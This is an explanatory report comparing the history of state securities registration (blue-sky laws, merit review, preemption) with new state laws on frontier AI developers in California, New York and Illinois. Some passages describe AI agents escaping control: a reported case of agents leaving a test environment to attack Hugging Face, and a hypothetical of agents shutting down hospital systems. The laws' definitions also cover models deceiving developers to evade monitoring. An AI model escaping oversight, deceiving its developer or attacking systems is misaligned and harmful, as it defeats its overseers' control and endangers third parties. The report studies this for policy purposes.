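# What the history of state securities registration predicts for state AI model registration

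## What is being compared?

American states have begun to require the developers of the most powerful AI models to file papers with them. The question is whether one state can usefully register a product that companies sell in every state. States have tried this before with stocks and bonds, through blue-sky laws. These state laws govern the sale of securities, usually by making the seller register with the state before selling. Kansas enacted the first comprehensive one in 1911, and forty-seven states adopted such laws between then and 1933, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *Kansas Blue Sky Laws* (2014).

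State securities registration has a mixed record. States ran registries for decades, and many of them let an official reject an offering. But sellers got around the registries by selling across state lines, companies complained about the cost of complying with many sets of rules, and in 1996 Congress overrode much of the system. Every state still has a securities law and can still prosecute fraud.

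### A security, an issuer and an offering

Suppose a bakery in Topeka wants $50,000 to open a second shop. It sells 10,000 shares at $5 each, and each share entitles its owner to part of the profits. Each share is a security. The bakery is the issuer, meaning the company that sells its own securities to raise money, and the sale of the shares is the offering. The bakery's bread is not a security, because someone who buys a loaf does not depend on the baker to earn a return.

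Some arrangements are harder to classify. In 1946, in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.*, the Supreme Court had to decide whether an economic interest in a Florida citrus grove was a security. It asked whether buyers were putting money into a common enterprise and expecting profits to come solely from the efforts of others. Courts still use that test, though they have relaxed the word "solely". Mirko and Knepper (2018), in *Securities Regulation*, describe the many cases since then in which judges have decided whether promissory notes, oil and gas interests and annuities are securities, sometimes with different results in different states. The classification depends on the arrangement between buyer and seller, whatever the seller calls it.

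Now suppose the bakery wants buyers in Missouri. It must register the offering with Missouri's securities office or find an exemption, and do the same in Nebraska if it wants buyers there too. *State Disclosure Regulation and the Allocation of Regulatory Responsibilities* (Sargent 1987) reports that every state securities act applies this basic rule to offers and sales inside the state, and that most transactions qualify for some exemption. An issuer that neither registers nor qualifies for an exemption commits a crime, and state courts generally do not accept ignorance of the rules as a defence.

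To register fully, the bakery sends the state documents about its business, its finances, the people who run it and the risks to investors, and pays a fee. It may then have to wait, for reasons that vary widely.

### Four levels of registration

People use "registration" for filings that give a state very different powers. Four levels are enough to sort these filings for both securities and AI.

1. An identity filing tells the state who a company is and whom to contact. The statement that New York will require from large AI developers is of this kind. The state can penalise a company that fails to file or files falsely, but it learns nothing about the product.

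2. A notice filing tells the state that something is happening and gives it no power to refuse. Many companies raise money privately under a federal exemption called Rule 506, for example. States cannot make them register, but most states ask for a copy of the short form that the company sends to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. A state can suspend sales if the form or the fee never arrives. It has no say over the terms.

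3. Reviewed disclosure means that an official reads the documents before the sale and sends back questions until the facts look complete. The SEC itself works this way. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (2012), a study by the auditors who work for Congress, describes the routine: staff comment, the company amends, and nobody can sell until the agency declares the registration effective. The staff do not judge whether the investment is a good one, so a terrible offering can pass if its documents describe it candidly.

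4. Merit review lets an official refuse an offering as unfair or unsound even if the issuer has disclosed everything about it. Reviewers look, for instance, at how much less the promoters paid for their shares than the public will pay. GAO found one state whose law called for three years of consistent earnings, which a two-year-old bakery could not show, although that state's administrator said that issuers had other ways to meet its requirements.

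Even reviewed disclosure can delay a seller for a long time. Under Regulation A, a lighter federal procedure for small public offerings, the SEC cleared 82 filings between 2002 and 2011, and GAO put the average wait at 228 days. SEC staff attributed the length mostly to the quality of the filings and how quickly companies replied. Whatever the cause, moving from notice filing to reviewed disclosure is a large step, because companies must wait for clearance instead of filing a form and carrying on.

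Securities lawyers classify registration in a way that does not match the four levels. *Preserve State Registration of Micro-Offerings and Finders* (2025), by NASAA, the association of state securities regulators, distinguishes registration by notification, coordination and qualification. These categories describe how an issuer files. Coordination lets an issuer reuse its SEC filings, while qualification requires a full set of documents for the state. Either can lead to reviewed disclosure or merit review, depending on the state. Notification was a simplified route for certain issuers, but the 2002 model state securities law dropped it because notice filing had essentially replaced it.

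A state can also change level without repealing its securities law. In June 1996 Wisconsin's legislature struck the words "unfair and inequitable" from its law, and state officials went from merit review to reviewed disclosure.

Those two levels are harder to separate in practice. Sargent, who interviewed state administrators and practising lawyers in the 1980s, thought the usual contrast was badly overdrawn. In Sargent's account, officials were making much of the law in comment letters and in negotiations with issuers' attorneys, where questions about disclosure were mixed with questions about fairness. Sargent did not claim to have a scientific sample, but the account is plausible, because an official who can delay a sale by asking for more facts has some leverage over its terms. An AI office that could review filings but not refuse them might acquire the same kind of influence.

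Antifraud authority, a state's power to investigate and punish deception, is separate from all four levels because it needs no registry. If the bakery falsely tells Missouri buyers that it has a supermarket contract, Missouri can act whether the bakery registered, had an exemption or had never heard of the registry. The Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions' *A Brief History of Securities Regulation* says that Wisconsin's antifraud law likewise covers every securities transaction in the state, even if the issuer doesn't have to file anything. New York's AI statute similarly bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that prohibition doesn't depend on developers filing anything. But officials usually need a false statement and some reason to look into it before they can use antifraud authority, whereas a registry gives them information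 before anyone has complained.

### Preemption and savings clauses

Preemption is federal law displacing state law. Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) explains that it rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and that Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also infer preemption when federal rules cover a field so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules, or when a state law conflicts with a federal law or obstructs its purpose. A savings clause is a provision in a federal law that leaves state law standing. The arguments for and against broad preemption are much the same in every industry. Supporters want uniform national rules and trust the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents want states to be free to experiment and think state officials answer more directly to voters.

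Section 18 of the federal Securities Act first preserved state law and later preempted part of it. From 1933 to 1996 it was a savings clause, which began "Nothing in this subchapter shall affect the jurisdiction of the securities commission" of any state. Since 1996 the section, now in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, has barred states from requiring registration of a class called covered securities and from imposing conditions based on their merits. States can still punish fraud and collect notice filings for many covered securities, though not for those that trade on a national exchange. Congress thus ended state-reviewed disclosure and merit review for one class of securities but left most of the states' lighter powers in place, and it could draw a similar line for AI.

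### What a state could register in AI

An AI model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. A very long series of numbers, called the model's weights, determines the output, and the developer sets those numbers by training the model on a great many examples. In 2024, NTIA, a technology policy agency in the US Commerce Department, described the two main ways of letting other people use a model. The developer can keep the weights on its own computers and offer access through a web page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send inputs and receive outputs. Or the developer can publish the weights for anyone to download. After that, it cannot withdraw them or see what people do with them, and users can keep sharing copies even if the original site removes the files.

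A state could therefore require a filing for the developer, the model or each release. The developer is the easiest to register because it has a name, an address and officers. Securities regulators similarly register brokerage firms separately from the offerings those firms sell.

A model is harder to define than a security because developers keep changing it. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* partly addresses this by defining a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). This gives states a numerical threshold, whereas securities law relies on a test that is argued over in court. But the threshold does not settle when a modified model becomes a new one.

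A model's release is the closest equivalent to a securities offering, because it has a date before which an official could review documents. New York requires a developer to publish a report on its own website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, California's law requires an identical report. Neither report is an application, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a state official to act on it.

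The method of release also affects how effective a state's refusal would be. A developer can switch off a model available only through an API the day after an official objects, but an objection comes too late if the weights are already public. A filing requirement tied to releases would miss a model that a developer uses only inside its own company, because New York's definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties.

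### What the comparison can support

A history like this one is good evidence about which pressures recur, such as complaints about cost. When the Supreme Court upheld three states' blue-sky laws in 1917, Justice McKenna conceded that they burdened honest business but replied, "It costs something to be governed." In 2012, small-business advocates and securities lawyers made the same complaint in interviews with GAO. AI developers who have to file in several states will very likely make it too. The dispute between national uniformity and state experimentation is at least as persistent, and it also arises in banking, air transport and drugs.

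The history of securities registration cannot predict when similar steps will happen for AI. Twenty-two years passed between the Kansas law and federal registration, and another sixty-three before Congress overrode the states. The federal government has already moved faster on AI. As the law firm Jones Walker pointed out, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, and more than a year before the act was to take effect.

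The comparison cannot give certain predictions, because there is only one American history of securities registration and accidents shaped it. Historians generally credit the 1929 stock market crash with producing the federal law of 1933, and we cannot know how long the states would have regulated securities alone without the crash.

The securities dates below up to 1996 come from the Wisconsin regulator's history. Later ones come from the notes to Title 15 and from Federal Register's *Amendments for Small and Additional Issues Exemptions Under the Securities Act* (2015). The dates for New York's law come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

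| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1911 | Kansas enacts the first comprehensive blue-sky law |
| 1917 | Supreme Court upholds state blue-sky laws |
| 1933 | Federal Securities Act, with a savings clause for state law |
| 1956 | Uniform Securities Act, a model law for states |
| 1996 | National Securities Markets Improvement Act preempts registration of covered securities |
| 2012 | Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act widens preemption |
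| 2015 | SEC rules and a further act of Congress widen it again |
| 2025 | California and New York enact frontier-model laws; executive order targets state AI regulation |
| 2026 | New York amends its law, effective January 1, 2027 |

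## What must AI developers file with states today?

Three states have enacted laws specifically for frontier models, and only California's is in force. That law, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final form on March 27, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, although some of its duties start a year later.

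The statutes are nearly copies of one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a single "core regulatory template". Long passages of their definitions match almost word for word in SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

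### The duties the three laws share

Some duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a model above the computing threshold. The heavier ones apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Revenue is an odd proxy for danger, since a well-funded start-up could train a very powerful model before it sold much. All three laws limit their civil penalties to large frontier developers, so a smaller company must still report a serious incident but faces no fine under these provisions if it doesn't.

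Each law targets catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. Bad medical advice to one patient is outside the definition.

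A large frontier developer must publish a frontier AI framework on its website. The framework must cover, among other topics, how the company decides whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does if so, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles models that get around oversight inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within thirty days.

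A company that breaks its own framework commits a violation, so the document has some force. But the company writes the framework, so it can lower its risk of a violation by promising little. New York's wording is slightly tougher. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. How much more companies write because of that wording will depend on whether New York's attorney general ever sues over a vague framework.

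Every frontier developer must post a transparency report by the day it releases a model. The basic version covers only the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large frontier developer must add summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in a system card, which developers usually publish with a new model anyway. The developer decides when a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, and its framework must explain how it makes that decision.

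Two kinds of paper go to state officials under all three laws. Large frontier developers send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This partly covers models that a company never releases. And every frontier developer reports critical safety incidents, of which there are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
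- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The public will see little of this. All three laws exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests. Companies can also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

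| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Agency | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, with the attorney general |
| Disclosure statement | None | Every two years | Every year |
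| Incident report due | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Required outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First public summary of incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

All three laws also let the state designate a federal rule on incident reports that is at least as strict as its own, and developers can then follow the federal rule instead. New York still requires copies of the federal reports. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires outside audits, but complying with such a rule satisfies the whole act. Registration by coordination does much the same for securities issuers.

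### New York's disclosure statement

New York's disclosure statement is the closest thing any state has to a registry of AI developers. Section 1428 of the amended act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless they have a current statement on file and have paid their share of the office's costs. On a plain reading, this covers a developer that only trains models in the state and one that only has users there.

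The statement gives the company's name and every name it does business under, its head office and each office in New York, and three people for officials to contact. A privately held company also lists everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50 percent or more, and many would have none. New York will register the developer without requiring the name, size, abilities or test results of any of its models.

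The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if a frontier model changes owners or the information changes materially. The office publishes a list of the companies that have filed, without their contact details.

The Department of Financial Services divides the cost of administering the act among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the act doesn't define how to calculate them. The department could base the shares on revenue or make them equal. Few companies have both the models and the revenue to qualify, so each share could be large even if the office is small. If the office cost a hypothetical $5 million a year and ten companies split the cost equally, each would owe $500,000.

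A developer that doesn't file, or doesn't correct false information, faces a fine of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, plus any assessments it owes. A full year of fines comes to $365,000, less than 0.02 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $2 billion. The attorney general might also seek the act's $1 million penalty for failing to transmit a required document, though the act doesn't say whether the disclosure statement is one. The section doesn't authorize officials to reject a complete statement or order an unregistered developer to stop. By contrast, an issuer that ignores state securities registration commits a crime.

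The office could expand this filing, though, because the statement must contain "all the information required by the office" and the items in the statute are only a minimum. A separate section lets the office write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, including that developers submit their frameworks. Officials could therefore turn an identity filing into something closer to a full disclosure document without new legislation. Their power covers information, and I see nothing in it that would support a rule requiring the office's approval before a release.

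Illinois copied the whole arrangement, including yearly renewal and a fee for each developer's share of costs. It also copied what appears to be a mistake. Both acts fine anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement on file, but neither defines that term. Starting January 1, 2027, two states will keep public lists of large frontier developers. California, which passed the first of these laws, does not keep one.

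### One developer's filings in 2027

Take a private company that had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has customers in all three states. It releases a new frontier model on June 1, 2027. At 9 a.m. on September 1 it learns that agents running on the model (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction) have escaped its control and shut down a hospital's computers, and that a patient was injured as a result. Because the loss of control injured someone, this is a critical safety incident under all three laws. The company's year looks like this:

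- **By January 1:** it files disclosure statements with the New York office and the Illinois agency and pays its share of costs in each state. It files nothing of the kind in California. Its framework is already online, because California has required one since 2026.
- **Every three months:** it sends each state's agency a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, and one text would probably do for all of them.
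- **By June 1:** it posts a transparency report on its own website. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reads the Illinois reports as starting only in 2028, but the act puts that date on the framework and the audit and gives no separate date for the reports. The company has to publish for California and New York anyway. To be safe in Illinois, it makes the summaries machine-readable.
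- **By 9 a.m. on September 2:** if lives are still in danger, it alerts the police or another suitable authority.
- **By 9 a.m. on September 4:** it reports the incident to the New York office, and to both the agency and the attorney general in Illinois.
- **By September 16:** it reports the incident to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The incident reports contain nearly the same facts: the date, why the event qualifies, and a short plain statement of what happened. Since the report will already be written, the company will probably send California its copy on September 4 too, so the 72-hour deadline may in practice become the national one. If the company misses every deadline, it risks fines of up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, which together equal 0.15 percent of its revenue.

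None of the three laws requires the company to withdraw the model or authorizes an official to order a withdrawal. If the company's own framework commits it to withdrawing the model, ignoring that commitment would be a violation.

In 2028 the company must also hire an independent auditor for Illinois. Neither of the other two states requires this (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The company and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure. Within thirty days the company posts a redacted copy of the report and sends one to the state. An auditor could find that a company fully complied even if its models were dangerous, as long as the company had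 followed its own framework.

### Where the duties fall on the four levels

The New York and Illinois disclosure statements are identity filings. The quarterly summaries and incident reports are notice filings. Officials must review the incident reports, but they do so after the event and can't delay anything, so these reports aren't reviewed disclosure.

Frameworks and transparency reports are harder to classify because companies post them instead of filing them. They contain much more than a notice filing usually does, but they give a state no more power before a release. The Illinois audit adds a real check, but a private firm carries it out once a year, and it isn't tied to the release of any particular model. These laws don't require a state official to read anything before a model goes on sale, so none of them provides for reviewed disclosure, let alone merit review.

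### What legislators dropped

Both California and New York started with stricter bills. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024, as a stricter version of SB 53. It would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to build in a way to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

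A working group of experts then wrote the governor a report on frontier AI policy that strongly emphasized transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged the sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, to turn SB 53 into a disclosure bill. Newsom signed this bill and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states.

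In 2025, New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that developers would also have had to adopt safety protocols before a release and give them to the authorities. The amended act repealed and replaced that text. It does not ban risky releases, and developers publish their frameworks instead of submitting them.

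Under either ban, the developer would have judged its own model's risk, and the attorney general could have sued later if the judgment was bad. This differs from merit review, in which an official approves the product in advance. But like merit review, such a ban lets a state object to a product even when its maker has disclosed everything about it. The current laws don't give states that power.

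New York also narrowed what counts as an incident. According to Jones Walker, the earlier version included the theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of a model. The amended act counts a theft of weights only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk comes true, and a failure of controls only if it meets similar conditions or involves a model deceiving its developer.

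No state has enacted registration or licensing of individual models. A New York Assembly bill first introduced in 2023, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, would have required developers of high-risk systems to register them and obtain licences, but it did not become law. The disclosure template spread to a third state in 2026.

### The record so far

California's law has been in force for eleven months, but most of its results are not public. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce its first anonymised summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. By the same date, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the computing and revenue thresholds. In New York, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the new office's rulemaking power among the act's features. The office must decide the form of the disclosure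 statement and how to divide costs before developers can comply on January 1.

The most important enforcement case of 2026 came from outside the filing system. On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, over an incident that July. Agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

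The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (Vinyas, 2026), lists the claims as nuisance, deceptive acts and unfair acts. An SB 53 violation could perhaps enter the case as an unlawful practice, particularly since the complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. But the Attorney General could have brought the claims in the caption even if SB 53 had never passed.

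The older laws offer the state a wider range of remedies. SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but no other remedy for breaches of its filing and publishing duties. The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but Bonta is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

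It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. Neither company has reported a death or an injury, so the attack would have to fall under the provision on models that deceive their developers. That provision excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies because the agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation. California could reply that the evaluation was meant to test hacking skills, not whether the agents would evade OpenAI's own controls. The state would also have to show that the episode materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's earlier wording, "critical failure of technical or administrative controls", would have fitted the July events much better.

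Investigators did get information that the public lacked. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Bonta still accuses the company of stonewalling his subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

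Private groups have sued under the same older law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which three other nonprofits joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its penalties, and the New York and Illinois laws expressly create no right for private parties to sue.

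States without a frontier law are suing too. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia announced separate suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. The eight states have the same lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical.

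## How did state securities registration work, and did merit review protect investors?

Merit review began in Kansas in March 1911. Unlike an AI developer today, a company that wanted to sell stock there needed approval from a state official, who could refuse. Historians and economists still disagree about whether merit review protected investors, partly because the best data from the period describe companies and include little about the people who bought their shares.

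### The Kansas law

Joseph Dolley, the Kansas bank commissioner, had been a grocer and then a banker in Maple Hill, a town of 277 people. He heard about a former neighbour who had sold his farm and put the money into New Mexico land that promoters said they were about to irrigate. When the farmer went to look, he found that his land lay above bare, steep hills. Dolley later said that "the only way to irrigate it would be from the moon" (Ress 2023, *Blue Sky, or Buyer Beware*). He decided that Kansas needed a law.

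It was not quite the first. Allen Matkins' *No Blue Sky For Almost A Half Century* points out that Nevada had imposed filing and disclosure duties on mining companies in 1909. The Kansas act covered companies in general, and it worked like this:

1. The company filed its business plan, copies of its contracts, a specimen of the stock or bond and a detailed account of its finances, and paid a fee of $2.50.
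2. The commissioner's staff examined the papers and could investigate further. Under a typical early law the company also paid for officials to travel and inspect its property, according to Mahoney and Mei (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation*.
3. The commissioner decided. As the Wisconsin Department of Financial Institutions quotes the act, he could bar a company whose organisation, plan or contracts were "unfair, unjust, inequitable or oppressive", or whose securities did not "promise a fair return".
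4. An approved company reported its finances twice a year, balanced its books every month and opened them to stockholders, would-be investors and the commissioner.

Selling securities without permission could bring ninety days in jail, even if the company was sound. Anyone who knowingly filed a false statement risked ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Most of the information went to the state. Investors could ask to see the books, but nobody had to send them a prospectus, so the law relied on the commissioner to review the documents well for them. The law also left the commissioner to decide what "fair" meant. The act did not mention sales commissions, for example, but Dolley examined them closely because agents were often keeping 30 to 50 percent of what Kansans paid for their shares. He told interviewers that 15 percent should be the limit.

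### What Dolley refused

In his first annual report on the law, which Mofsky (1970) quotes in *Reform of the Blue Sky Laws*, Dolley wrote that his department had investigated between 1,400 and 1,500 companies, given permits to fewer than 100, and saved Kansans at least $6 million.

The records show a smaller operation. Thomas Mulvey, whom Ress counts as an advocate for securities firms, found 111 applications and 49 approvals in the files from March 1911 to April 1913, which left 62 companies, or 56 percent, without permission. *The Impact of Investor Protection Law on Corporate Policy* (Agrawal 2009) treats all 62 as refusals, though a few may have withdrawn. Dolley may have been counting every promoter his staff looked into, including those who never applied. But a companion study, *The First Securities Law* (Ress 2023), finds that the fees Dolley's office collected also point to a modest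 scale. At $2.50 each, 111 applications would have brought in $277.50. The $6 million can't be checked, because it depends on how much the refused companies would have sold in Kansas and how much the buyers would then have lost.

Even on Mulvey's count, Dolley's office turned away more companies than it let in. Some of them were plainly fakes:

- An Oklahoma promoter had endorsements from bankers for a revolutionary battery. Dolley sent the idea to the electrical engineers at what is now Kansas State University, who called it an "absolute fake" within a month.
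- A company said it was buying 125,000 acres of banana land in Central America for $2.50 an acre, when similar land sold for $20. Dolley wrote to the government that had supposedly signed the contract and learned that it had repudiated the deal.
- The Sunny Kansas Sanitarium for Tuberculosis promised 12 percent a year, and the only money available to pay it came from selling more stock.

In each case someone in the office checked a claim and found it false. Other refusals rested on judgment. Dolley rejected a railroad that forecast heavy traffic from thinly settled country and had no track yet. He thought some businesses shouldn't sell shares to the public because they weren't operating yet, relied on unproven technology or had founders who had put in too little of their own money. Many companies that later succeeded would have failed that test in their first year.

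His office also let bad investments through. The Kansas Casualty and Surety Company won approval in 1912 and sold stock to about 950 people, who invested an average of $287 each. It never came close to paying the dividends it had promised, and it closed after a poor year in 1921. The office also failed to prevent a fake railroad promotion that fooled Kansans.

### The man who never filed

Don Moun Day, a Topeka promoter, sold $200 contracts for five-acre plots on a New Mexico land grant without ever applying for a permit. The plots were supposedly next to a sugar refinery, but the refinery did not exist. The contracts worked out to $40 an acre. Moun Day had paid $165 for an option to buy the whole tract at $4 an acre, and the option expired while he was still selling.

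He sold the contracts for about two years after the Kansas act took effect. Then worried buyers began writing to the commissioner's office, by then under Dolley's successor. Carl Peterson, who ran the office's blue-sky department, travelled to New Mexico, read the water records and found that somebody else held the rights to nearly all the water. Moun Day sued to block the investigation. The Kansas Supreme Court threw out his suit and put his companies into receivership, and a federal court later sent him to prison for two years for mail fraud. Peterson estimated that Moun Day and his wife had cleared as much as $500,000.

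Ress treats the case as a success for the law, and in an important respect it was, because selling without a permit was itself an offence and Kansas could go after Moun Day before it knew of any fraud. But he was not in the registry, and officials learned what he was doing from complaints. Mofsky thought this was a general weakness. He believed state administrators put so much effort into judging the offerings companies filed that they seldom got to the promoters who filed nothing.

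### The laws spread

According to a political scientist of the time, quoted by the North Carolina Secretary of State, almost every state wrote to Kansas for a copy of the act. Within two years, 23 other states had some kind of blue-sky law. Mahoney and Mei, who searched digitised statutes, count 24 by the end of 1913. By 1933, every state but Nevada had one.

Only about half of the early state securities laws closely followed the Kansas act. Mahoney and Mei find that twelve of the 24 early laws they study did. Ress puts eleven states in that group and nine more in a second group, where officials could ban only offerings they thought fraudulent. Maine prohibited fraud but didn't require advance approval. New York, where most of the big securities firms were, didn't pass a law until the 1920s, and that law didn't require advance approval either.

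Federal judges struck down several Kansas-style laws in 1914. The court in the Michigan case objected that the law covered securities that were "honest, valid, and safe" and stopped an experienced investor from knowingly taking a gamble. *Blue Sky Laws* (DRE 2023), an essay for the Legal History Blog, says that Michigan, Kansas and other states responded with new laws under which officials could refuse only fraudulent securities, and that the Supreme Court upheld laws of this milder kind in 1917. But according to Ress, the 1915 Kansas amendments listed seven grounds for refusal, including an unfair or inequitable business plan and a share price higher than the company's assets justified. Neither is fraud in the ordinary sense, so Kansas at least seems to have kept merit review.

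State securities administrators were often weak. Nebraska gave the job to the official who inspected rights of way for its railroad commission. Some administrators lost their posts when a new governor wanted to reward friends, and several states had bribery scandals. In some places the office stopped investigating dealers and asked them for letters of reference instead. Investment bankers also persuaded legislators to exempt securities already listed on a stock exchange. By the end of the 1920s, the companies that states could still refuse to register were mostly small and new.

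### Who wanted these laws?

In 1991, the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller challenged the usual explanation that states acted to stop rampant fraud. Campbell notes in *The Insidious Remnants of State Rules Respecting Capital Formation* that they accepted that fraud happened but thought nobody had proved it was rampant. They put more weight on a contest between interest groups, in which small banks had a lot at stake. A farmer who bought stock usually paid for it by withdrawing a deposit. If the law made stock harder and more expensive to sell, the deposit was more likely to stay in the bank.

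Dolley fits this account fairly well. He regulated banks and had run one himself. After surveying the state's banks, he argued that customers were withdrawing deposits to buy securities, and he promised that his law would keep "Kansas money for Kansas investments". He could still have been sincere about fraud, since a banker could easily believe that stock salesmen were cheating his neighbours and also notice that his bank was losing deposits.

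In *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws*, Mahoney (2003) tested whether public interest, interest-group pressure or ideology best explained when states passed their first blue-sky laws. He used event history analysis, which here estimates how likely a state without a law was to pass one in a given year. The strength of progressive lobbies, part of a reform movement that also backed laws on working conditions and public health, heavily influenced whether a state passed a law. The prevalence of small banks had more influence on what kind of law it was. Stricter laws also raised small banks' profits.

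Ress disagrees with both explanations. No Progressive platform included blue-sky laws, and several Progressive Republicans in the Kansas House voted against Dolley's bill, one of them complaining that it replaced "the brains of the people" with those of the bank department. The bill got the votes of 48 of the 71 Republicans and 16 of the 53 Democrats. Ress thinks the law came from the habits of small towns, where "buyer beware" makes little sense because people have to keep dealing with each other. This is convincing about Dolley and Maple Hill, but it is weaker evidence against Mahoney's result, which is about averages across the whole country, so Kansas could be an exception.

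If Mahoney is right, a strict law is poor evidence that a state had a serious fraud problem, because the state may just have had a lot of small banks.

### Merit review grown up

By the 1960s states had turned "unfair" into written formulas, though lawyers still complained that some offices kept theirs unpublished. Take the Topeka bakery again, selling 10,000 shares to the public at $5 each. An official in a merit state would have gone through questions like these:

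- **Cheap stock.** Suppose the founders had bought 10,000 shares for themselves at 10 cents each. After the sale the company has $51,000 in cash from 20,000 shares, or $2.55 a share (ignoring the first shop). The public has put in 98 percent of the money and owns half the company. Many states limited this gap, made founders invest a minimum amount, or locked up their shares until the company met an earnings or dividend test.
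- **Selling costs.** States capped commissions and other expenses. A 15 percent cap would let the bakery spend $7,500 of its $50,000 on selling the shares.
- **Price.** Some states compared the share price with yearly earnings per share. If the bakery earned 20 cents a share and the ceiling was twenty times earnings, the most it could charge would be $4, and the offering would fail.
- **Votes.** States restricted shares without voting rights, which would let the founders take the public's money and keep all the control.
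- **Options and warrants.** These are rights to buy more shares later at a fixed price, and states limited how many insiders and underwriters could hold.

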